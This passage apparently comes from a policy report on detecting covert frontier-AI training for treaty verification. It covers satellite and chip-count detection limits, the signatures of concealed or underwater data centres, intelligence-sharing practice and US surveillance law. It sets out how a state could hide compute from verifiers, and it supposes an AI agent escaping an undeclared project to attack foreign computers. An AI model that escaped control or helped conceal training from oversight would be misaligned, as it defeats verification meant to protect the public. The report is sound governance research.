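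For known AI data centres, researchers often use documents to decide which images to examine. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, when published satellite images don't show where a site is, researchers use AI tools to search documents, and a building permit often gives a more precise address. They then check images of that address for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations.

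An interceptor could start the same process. Suppose a chiller company's email mentions a delivery near a small town with 40 industrial buildings, and the agency is confident that one of them is a hidden data centre. It orders satellite images and finds one building with far more cooling than its neighbours. If the images have the same error rates as before, that alarm is about 70% likely to be right, compared with 2% in the search of 20,000 sites, mostly because the email reduced the number of candidates. The agency can then watch the building's network links and find out whose phones are there every day.

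The search for Osama bin Laden followed a similar course. In 2010 American intelligence used an intercepted phone call to locate his courier, followed the man to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and watched it from above. The compound had no phone or internet connection, which seemed odd for such a large house. Even so, officials' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 95%.

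Using one source to direct another can bias analysts. An analyst who knows that an intercept led to a building may mistake a dairy for a data centre. The agency could guard against this bias by mixing the image with pictures of ordinary buildings and asking an analyst who hasn't read the intercept to pick out the suspicious one.

### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a hidden site must be before each detection method stops working. They conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Detection at this size relies mostly on satellites, and cooling equipment is the main clue.

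| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Why it does or doesn't stand out | Training possible in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of about 2,000 m² | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units are on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10²³ FLOP |

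The last column uses the earlier H100 assumptions and shows why the limit matters. A satellite analyst could easily mistake a site with 1,000 H100s for a supermarket, yet such a site could reach the prohibition threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about a month and the European threshold in about ten months.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes largely from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They give no false-alarm rate, so it's unclear from their account how many of its alarms would be right in a real search. They also caution that one open study showing detection is possible at 10 MW doesn't show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies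 may do better.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is less optimistic about searching from scratch. It suggests that even sites of 50–100 MW or more may have buildings too generic for an analyst to identify without already knowing where they are. A program like Clymer's can recognise a data centre in a picture and still produce too many false alarms to be used to search a whole country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

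Satellites are much better at checking claims about a known site. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and later images suggested that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

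The second site in the Federation of American Scientists' study, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how precise such estimates are. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at roughly 200 to 500 MW from the cooling equipment visible from above, and the published figure is 300 MW. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, when xAI had permission for 15.

Electricity records provide another clue, if the utility cooperates. A steady load of 10 MW is conspicuous, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. US officials have identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A developer that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in the utility's records. Seismic and acoustic sensors might pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but they have to be close to the site, so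 they can help confirm a suspicion but aren't suited to searching a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the smallest site that signals intelligence could find. That limit would be hard to set because what an interceptor learns depends more on how the operator behaves than on the size of the site. A site with 1,000 chips whose manager orders spare parts by ordinary email might be easier to find than one with 50,000 chips and strict security. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that whistleblower programmes and tracking each chip from the factory could still work if a developer split its training across fairly small sites.

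### What a count of the chips can add

Counting the world's chips gives evidence that doesn't depend on what a building looks like. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced most of the world's advanced AI chips to their owners, but that its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. The catalogue focuses on large sites that could be verified through public sources, so a broader search would find more.

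Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That limit is too high to rule out much, since a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000. Five hidden sites with 10,000 chips each would hold 50,000 chips, or about 0.25% of the world total. To notice that they were missing, an auditor would have to count the rest almost perfectly, including chips that were broken, scrapped or waiting in a warehouse.

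The count is more useful for checking a suspicion about one company. If a company bought 60,000 chips and its known data centres have room for 40,000, an investigator could reasonably ask where the other 20,000 are. The question is useful even if the explanation is a delayed building project.

### Sites that somebody is trying to hide

The 10 MW limit assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They add that there is very little research on concealment.

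*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The site would draw about 150–200 MW and need 75 to 100 steel pods, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares.

One might expect the heat to give it away, but a current carries heat off quickly. If the site releases P watts into water moving at v metres per second, and the heat spreads over a width w and a depth d, the water warms by

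ΔT = P ÷ (c × v × w × d),

where c is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, about 4 million joules. With 200 MW, a width of 100 metres, a depth of 10 metres and a current of 0.17 metres per second, the water warms by about 0.3 °C. The sea surface naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, and coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a lake or a sheltered bay, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a state that wanted to hide the site would avoid calm water.

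Sound is a slightly better clue. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 cycles per second, depending on the country's power supply, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. That would usually put the microphone inside the state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so an analyst would still need to show what was making it.

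The construction work would be much harder to hide. The pods would have to come from one of perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards, and only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position. If one turned its transponder off, radar satellites could still detect it, and the missing signal would itself be suspicious. Ships would also have to keep returning for repairs, because a large training run needs frequent hands-on maintenance. But if the state had laid the cable before monitoring began, or as part of what looked like a wind farm, the watchers might see nothing suspicious.

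Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible but much harder than the alternatives. A state could put the chips in a mine, where technicians can reach them, or in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. Such a site might be easier to detect once it was running, but building it would leave fewer clues. For a determined violator, the two-million-building search is therefore more realistic than the 20,000-site one, and a tip about where to look becomes more important.

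### Three cases from the past

Intelligence agencies have made both kinds of error with other weapons, missing a real programme and suspecting one that did not exist.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected weapons work, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

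Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme. If 30,000 people each had the 0.1% yearly chance of a slip assumed earlier for a well-vetted project, there would have been about 30 slips a year. Either Soviet secrecy was much better than that, or slips occurred and nobody abroad heard or understood them. The programme could also pass as legitimate work, as an AI project could. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Similarly, the same chips can serve a permitted model or train a forbidden one.

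The agencies made the opposite error at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had detected a huge underground complex, with thousands of workers digging into a mountain. Officials suspected North Korea was building a nuclear reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. Either would have broken a 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme. After months of negotiation and promises of food aid, an American team visited in May 1999 and found an unfinished complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded the tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor.

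The satellites had correctly shown a large excavation, but the analysts were wrong about its purpose. The same problem would arise with an AI site, because outsiders can see the most during construction, before the building contains any chips. Waiting is also risky, because an operator with nine months' warning could remove a lot of servers. While attention was on the tunnels, North Korea was acquiring technology for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

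In Iraq, analysts misread what intercepted conversations meant. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played recordings of Iraqi officers to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. In one, an officer said that his unit had "evacuated everything" before inspectors arrived. In another, an officer ordered the words "nerve agents" removed from radio instructions. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, concluded that such orders had been part of an attempt to comply by clearing out anything left from old programmes.

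The intercepts were real, and analysts misread them mainly because of Iraq's history, not because of the translations. They knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so they read an order to clean up as an order to conceal. An AI company could create the same ambiguity by telling its staff to delete old training files before an inspection.

Other sources seemed to support the intercepts, but they were not independent of the suspicion or of one another. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had seen growing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, possibly because satellites had begun to photograph those sites more often. Powell also cited four human sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Most of the detail came from one man, code-named Curveball, whose account proved false. US military intelligence had already warned that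 another of the four was a fabricator.

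## How intelligence agencies share what they detect

Powell could play those recordings because the United States had decided it was willing to let Iraq hear them. Agencies rarely make that choice. An intercept stays useful only while the target keeps using the same phone, cable or mail provider, so agencies limit who may know about it. Those limits can also keep a detection from the people who could act on it.

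### From an intercept to its readers

Suppose the NSA reads an email in which the manager of a building registered as a warehouse asks a chiller company to urgently repair 13 MW of cooling equipment. The manager writes that the "training hall" cannot go offline before the end of the month. GCHQ has separately learned the building's address from a phone it monitors. Policymakers in Washington and officials who enforce export controls may need this information. The Japanese government may also need it if a Japanese company supplied some of the equipment, as may treaty inspectors if a treaty existed.

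Classification is the first limit on sharing. Under American rules, information is Top Secret only if its disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Intercepts often carry a further marking that restricts them to people cleared for communications intelligence. Readers must also need the report for their work. An export-control official may need a report but lack the clearance or a secure computer to read it on.

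The NSA also can't freely reuse the address from the British report. Under originator control, the agency that produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. An analyst who wants to quote it in a new report or send it to another department needs that agency's permission. Between governments this is called the third-party rule. Under it, the NSA may not give British material to Japan without Britain's consent. Scher and colleagues note that the rule may even keep shared intelligence from oversight bodies.

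Agencies get around some of this with a tear line. The analyst writes the full report, draws a line, and puts a version underneath that leaves out the source. In the days of paper, the recipient could tear off the lower part and pass it on. In this case, the two versions might read:

- **Above the line:** In an email to a chiller company, the site manager asked for an urgent repair and said that the training hall could not go offline this month.
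- **Below the line:** A building in the town's industrial district probably contains a large data centre that is training an AI model.

Agencies can share the lower-classification version much more widely, but its readers are less able to question it. The manager might have meant a room where the company trains its staff. Someone who saw the email could raise that possibility, but someone who saw only the tear line would not know that the report relied on a phrase that could be misread.

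Tear lines also make it harder to notice that two reports share an origin, such as one from Washington and one from London based on the same email. And the tear line can still expose the source. If only three people knew about the repair, the target would know where to look for the leak from even a vague mention of cooling problems.

### Alliances, bilateral deals and companies

The address would probably have reached the NSA without a special request. Under the UKUSA agreement of 1946, which the two governments published in 2010, Britain and the United States exchange nearly everything they produce from foreign communications, from raw traffic to translations, unless one of them specifically excludes something. Each also agreed not to show this material to third parties without the other's consent. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had joined by 1956, forming the group now called the Five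 Eyes.

Other arrangements are narrower. Outsiders know about them mostly from leaks, including documents The Intercept published in 2018, and from a 2020 article by the Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs.

| Arrangement | Members besides the Five Eyes | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| SIGINT Seniors Europe | Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | At first intelligence on the Soviet military, later mainly on terrorism |
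| SIGINT Seniors Pacific | France, India, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand | Mainly intelligence on terrorism |
| Maximator (without the Five Eyes) | Denmark, France, Germany, Netherlands, Sweden | Intercepted messages and weaknesses in ciphers; each member does its own decoding |

States also make bilateral deals. A 2009 memorandum that The Guardian published in 2013 set terms for the NSA to give Israel raw intercepts, which is unusually generous for a country outside the Five Eyes. A common ally can also pass intelligence between two governments that don't want to deal with each other directly. Under a 2014 arrangement on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, Japan and South Korea could each send intelligence to the United States, which passed it to the other with the sender's approval.

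Companies usually receive conclusions without the evidence. In the example, American officials might want a server maker to stop supplying the buyer behind the warehouse. Export rules allow the Commerce Department to notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain sales, and the department doesn't have to explain what prompted the letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. Withholding the evidence protects the source, but the company can't easily correct a mistake, even though its sales records might show that the servers went somewhere else.

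### Foreign AI as an intelligence target

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains the clearest public instruction to collect intelligence on foreign AI. It recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and other bodies collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. This closely matches the problem of covert training, though the plan doesn't say how to collect the intelligence or who would receive it. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 was more defensive, ordering a review of intelligence priorities to better detect foreign threats to American AI and chip companies.

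The NSA's AI Security Center, announced in September 2023, has published work on protecting AI systems, not on finding hidden training runs. In April 2024, the center and cybersecurity agencies from all the Five Eyes countries issued advice on deploying AI securely. In the intelligence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026, Congress asked the center for guidance on defending AI technology against theft and sabotage.

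By early December 2026 no government had announced an allied arrangement for detecting foreign training. Three American agencies issued the September advisory on distillation without a foreign partner. The Five Eyes wouldn't need a new agreement, since UKUSA already covers foreign communications in general, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about whether they are looking. A new agreement would matter more for Japan or the Netherlands, which make or supply parts of the chip industry's equipment but are outside UKUSA.

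### Recent strains among the allies

An official from a Five Eyes country said the United States had shared less intelligence on several platforms over the past year, although Washington had given no formal sign of a change. The official's account appears in Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth Imposed New Limits on US-Canada Defense Ties*, which summarises a November 2026 Washington Post report mainly about a classified directive restricting American defence ties with Canada. The Pentagon said the directive would not affect intelligence sharing.

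Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, has sought new partners to reduce the country's dependence on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a wider trend among American allies towards autonomy in intelligence.

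Allies may also withhold information because of what the receiver would do with it. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on such boats were illegal. A government might similarly withhold a data centre's location if it feared that an ally would attack the site.

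Sharing within one government can fail too. *'Little lily pads'* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who described delays and temporary stoppages in intelligence sharing between American agencies and in reports to Congress. According to the report, the CIA had stopped writing assessments jointly with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the different agencies, and some analysts were avoiding conclusions that contradicted the White House. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the council's work. None of these accounts mentions AI, but evidence of a hidden training run would probably be scattered across several agencies, and someone would have to combine it.

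### Three nuclear disclosures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers the best record of what happens when states give intelligence to an international body. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's use of such intelligence on Iran and North Korea as a precedent for their draft treaty, but these cases are less encouraging than a short citation suggests.

North Korea had told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, but samples that inspectors took in 1992 suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite images of two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, one of which North Korea had tried to disguise. The board demanded access to the sites. North Korea objected that the IAEA was acting on a hostile state's intelligence, and in March it announced that it would leave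 the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It never allowed the requested inspection of the two sites.

The images convinced the board partly because the inspectors had their own samples. The images explained a discrepancy the agency had already found, so the board didn't have to trust the Americans about everything. An AI treaty body that received an intercept about an unknown warehouse might have nothing of its own to compare it with.

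American, British and French agencies watched Iran build an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, for several years before they told the IAEA. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new plant, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. The three governments then briefed the IAEA, and their leaders announced the discovery on 25 September. Inspectors visited a month later and confirmed that the plant existed. In November the IAEA's board told Iran to stop building it, with Russia and China voting in favour.

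The agencies had strengthened their case by waiting, which they could do because such a plant takes years to build. Inspectors could also enter the building, and Iran could no longer deny that the plant existed, though it could still dispute what the plant was for.

**Syria, 2007.** Israel obtained photographs from inside a building in eastern Syria that resembled a North Korean reactor, and showed its evidence to the United States. Neither told the IAEA before Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, and the United States briefed the agency only in April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building on the site. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, criticised both the bombing and the delay in informing the agency. Inspectors who visited in June 2008 found particles of processed uranium, but the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building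 had very likely been a reactor. Russia and China opposed action by the UN Security Council, which took none.

American officials said they had kept quiet partly because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate, so protecting a source was not their only reason. The IAEA could still find uranium nine months after the bombing, but a data centre would leave less to find because chips leave no equivalent of uranium particles in the soil.

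In all three cases, the accusers publicly relied on images and site visits and did not publish an intercept. A state can't move a mountain that a satellite has photographed, but it can replace a phone the same afternoon it learns of an intercept.

### Inspections as cover for interception in Iraq

Intelligence can also flow in the wrong direction. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so governments lent it experts and passed it tips, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it.

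Iraqi security units were moving evidence ahead of the inspectors, so from 1996 UNSCOM's teams brought scanners to listen to the units' radio traffic. The commission ran this operation itself but needed friendly governments to decode the recordings. In 1998 the United States took over much of the work. The intercepts then went to the NSA, and American officials decided what UNSCOM would get back.

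In early 1999, The Washington Post and other newspapers reported that American intelligence had also hidden interception equipment in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. According to the Post, UNSCOM had not known about the equipment, which picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons.

Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and the accusation now turned out to be partly true. Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors had left that December, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country. The scandal made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them information in exchange. Inspectors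 didn't resume work in Iraq until November 2002.

The devices proposed for AI data centres would be an even better place for a spy to hide equipment than UNSCOM's cameras were. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues lets the operator check what it sends to the inspectors, but it does not prevent an inspector from carrying in a second device.

### Giving intelligence to an AI treaty body

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a Coalition Technical Body with a division to receive intelligence from member states. Members would gather this intelligence with their own national technical means, but the treaty would not oblige them to spy. The division would promise confidentiality and would have to convince intelligence services that sharing posed little risk to their methods. Scher and colleagues think giving the body its own intelligence service would be unprecedented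 and unnecessary, since every state would already want to know whether someone was building superintelligence.

The draft requires the body to give the United States and China, unlike other members, all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. If Britain reported the warehouse and it was in China, the Chinese government would get the report, so Britain would presumably submit a tear line or nothing. The rule makes sense politically, because neither power would trust a body that kept secrets from it, but it undermines the promise of confidentiality in the case where a source would need it most.

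A report could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the draft's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so a suspected state with a seat could block it however good the intelligence was. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and even so no member has ever requested one.

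Baker reports that nuclear inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, because the political bar for doing so is lower there. An intelligence tip is more useful to a body that can check it without first overcoming diplomatic opposition. A low bar also lets members harass one another with weak claims, so the draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

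The draft's other procedures are fast by diplomatic standards. A state accused of breaking the rules would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the warehouse, with room for about 10,000 H100s, could pass the draft's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. If the run began on the day of the complaint, it would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the time the explanation was due.

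The draft also gives national governments several jobs inside the inspection system. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, auditors from the two countries would work inside high-risk organisations, and each power would run its own verification effort based on its intelligence agencies. After the UNSCOM affair, an inspected country could reasonably ask who an auditor was really working for. The United States and China might accept this arrangement from each other because each would have people in the other's organisations, but a smaller country would have no such leverage.

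Members could also act before the body had reached a finding. The draft allows sabotage or military strikes against a state, as a last resort, if there is "credible evidence" that it is trying to build superintelligence. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, name the activities and assets it targeted, and say when it will stop, but the draft does not list the evidence among these required disclosures. The council would review the strike afterwards, when there might be little left to inspect, as in Syria.

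Harack and colleagues propose a system that relies less on shared intelligence because its evidence would come from devices inside data centres, but a warehouse used for covert training would not have these devices.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, alongside the dialogue on "super intelligence". The American and Chinese statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical apart from the name of the technology, and neither defines an incident.

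The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the US and China would each use the channel to alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that each government would send warnings about its own models. It added that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

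The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described similar uses. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an alert might follow when an autonomous AI agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo thought both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He also said whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

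This design doesn't suit a claim that the other side is secretly training a model. Such a claim is an accusation, and no rule between the two countries forbids the training. Making the claim would also give the accused country the first chance to find the leak. The United States could ask about a particular building without saying why, but China could decline to answer, and the question alone would reveal that someone had noticed the building.

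The channel could carry a narrower message. If an AI agent escaped from an undeclared project and attacked foreign computers, the victim could report the attack and ask where the agent came from. The evidence would be in the victim's own logs, which the victim could share without revealing intercepted communications.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled partly on the two countries' military maritime talks. It would develop shared definitions and routinely exchange information about risks and incidents. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Political disputes can still interrupt them, as when China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The maritime talks resumed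 only in April 2024.

The Cold War offers a closer model for private accusations. From the 1970s, American and Soviet officials used a Standing Consultative Commission to raise complaints about each other's compliance with arms treaties. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences prohibited it. The United States raised it in the commission. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989. The commission gave the two sides somewhere to argue about a specific rule, which the AI channel still lacks.

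### When showing the evidence destroys it

An agency that knows about the warehouse could tell nobody and keep reading the manager's emails. It would probably learn how the training was going and perhaps find other sites. If it published the emails, it might persuade others to act, but the manager would soon stop writing such emails.

The choice can be put as a rough inequality. Disclosure is worthwhile if

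a × B > q × S,

where a is how much disclosure raises the chance that others act, B the benefit if they do, q the chance that disclosure ends the source, and S the value of what the source would still have provided. Nobody could measure these precisely, but the inequality helps to explain why covert training is a harder case than Fordow. The benefit of stopping a training run falls as the run nears its end, and the whole run may last only a month or two. The source keeps its value for the next run. An agency that waits for certainty may therefore find that it has less reason to disclose than when it started.

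In 1917, British intelligence found one way to share an intercepted message without revealing how it had intercepted it. It had decoded a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States, but it had obtained the telegram partly by tapping a cable that carried American diplomatic traffic, which it could hardly admit to Washington. British agents got another copy from a telegraph office in Mexico City that Britain could show instead. The German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, then confirmed that the telegram was real.

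Agencies could similarly use an intercepted email about AI training to choose which building to photograph, then show the photograph and keep the email secret. This works if the second source is convincing by itself. A photograph of large chillers would show that the building needs a lot of cooling, but the claim that someone is training a model there would still rest on the email.

At other times a government discloses what it intercepted and accepts that it may lose the source. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the United States played intercepted recordings of the pilot to the UN Security Council, and the Soviet Union admitted the same day that its aircraft had destroyed the plane. The recordings had come from a Japanese listening post, so Japan had to agree first. The Soviet air force reportedly changed its frequencies afterwards.

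A middle course is to show the email privately to a few governments and let them vouch for it. This risks the source less, but other countries have to trust governments that trust the accuser. It would work best among allies, who need the least persuading. The United States and China would each be unlikely to accept the word of the other's partners, such as Russia or Britain, about an intercept.

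Nuclear test bans avoid much of the conflict between sharing evidence and protecting sources, because their members collect evidence together. Baker describes an international network of 300 stations that detect the sound waves and airborne particles from a nuclear test. The members share the data, so a state can point to a suspicious reading without revealing a secret source. No known signal from covert training travels as far as those from a nuclear test. Until researchers find one that does, a single agency will probably hold the first clue to a hidden site and have to decide how much of it to reveal.

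## Legal limits on interception

An agency needs legal authority to look for signs of covert training. That authority comes mostly from its own country's laws, because international law leaves peacetime spying largely unregulated. Legislators wrote most of these laws with terrorists, foreign armies and drug traffickers in mind, so deciding whether they cover a training run takes some interpretation. In the United States, the answer depends on who is training the model and where the chips are.

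| Who is training, and where | Main American rules | May the NSA intercept? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign military laboratory, abroad | Executive Orders 12333 and 14086 | Yes, without a court order |
| A foreign private company, abroad | The same two orders | Yes, for national security but not to help American competitors |
| A foreign company that rents chips in the United States | Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which has lapsed but still operates until March 2027 | Probably, if the target is the company's staff abroad |
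| An American company, at home | Title I of FISA | Only with a court order, and secret training alone would not justify one |

### American collection abroad

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most of what the NSA collects outside the United States. It lets agencies gather information about the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organisations and persons. A covert training run abroad fits that description, whether the laboratory belongs to an army or a company. The NSA needs no court approval when it collects the data abroad and the target is a foreigner abroad. According to the House Intelligence Committee (2023), Congress deliberately excluded foreigners outside the United States when it drafted FISA in 1978.

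President Biden added limits in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022). The order lists twelve legitimate objectives for signals intelligence. Two of them fit covert AI training well, although AI is not itself on the list. The first is understanding the capabilities of foreign governments and bodies acting for them. The second is understanding foreign organisations that pose "a current or potential threat" to national security, which could include a private company if its model looked dangerous enough. An agency must also consider less intrusive sources first, so the NSA shouldn't intercept a developer's email to learn something that a building permit would show.

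The order is much stricter about bulk interception, the method most likely to reveal a project that nobody suspected. Agencies may use material they collect in bulk only to protect against:

- terrorism and hostage-taking
- espionage, sabotage and assassination
- weapons of mass destruction "or related technologies"
- cyber threats
- threats to American or allied personnel
- transnational crime, including sanctions evasion related to the other items.

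Assessing a foreign government's capabilities is a legitimate objective for targeted collection, but it isn't on this shorter list, so government lawyers would have to fit AI training under one of the six headings. They might argue that a model able to design a pathogen is a technology related to weapons of mass destruction, or that a model built for hacking is a cyber threat. Chip smuggling would count only if they could tie it to another heading. A very large training run doesn't fit any of the six headings on size alone.

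There are two ways around this. The president can add purposes to the list, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security, so outsiders can't be sure that AI isn't already on the list. The bulk rules also exempt data that an agency uses only in the first technical phase of a targeted operation and then quickly deletes. The NSA might use this exemption to briefly copy everything on a link while it works out which addresses belong to a data centre it has already decided to target.

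The order also forbids agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets in order to give American companies a commercial advantage, but they may collect the same secrets to protect national security. A training log, for example, would show how much computation a Chinese company had used and which of its methods worked. The NSA could read the log to judge how capable the model would be, but it could not collect the log to pass the methods to OpenAI. The rule depends on the agency's purpose, which the Chinese company has no way to check. The distinction is also becoming harder to draw, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls American technological dominance a national security imperative. A lawyer who took that literally could describe almost any help for an American AI company as a security measure.

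A president can revoke this executive order, but doing so could be expensive. The agreement that lets companies move personal data from the European Union to the United States relies on it (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*). Philippe Latombe, a French politician, has asked the EU's highest court to strike the agreement down, partly because of American surveillance. Officials on both sides said in November that they did not think recent legal developments endangered the agreement (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

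### Foreign developers who use American services

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in 2008 for targets who are abroad but whose data passes through the United States, such as a foreign engineer with an American email account or a foreign company that rents chips from an American cloud provider. A special court approves the government's procedures once a year, and the agencies choose individual targets without seeking its approval for each one. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

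The agencies may seek only "foreign intelligence information", which includes information about a foreign power or foreign territory that relates to national defence, security or foreign affairs (definition reproduced in Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025). Information about secret AI training in a rival country would qualify. But the yearly approvals may be narrower. By 2023 the government had acknowledged three, covering foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, and weapons proliferation. A state laboratory fits the first, but a private company with no government ties might not fit any.

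Section 702 is also a poor tool for finding unknown projects, because the NSA needs a known target. In 2024 Congress banned the collection of messages that only mention a target, so the agency couldn't use Section 702 to search American networks for every message containing a project's code name.

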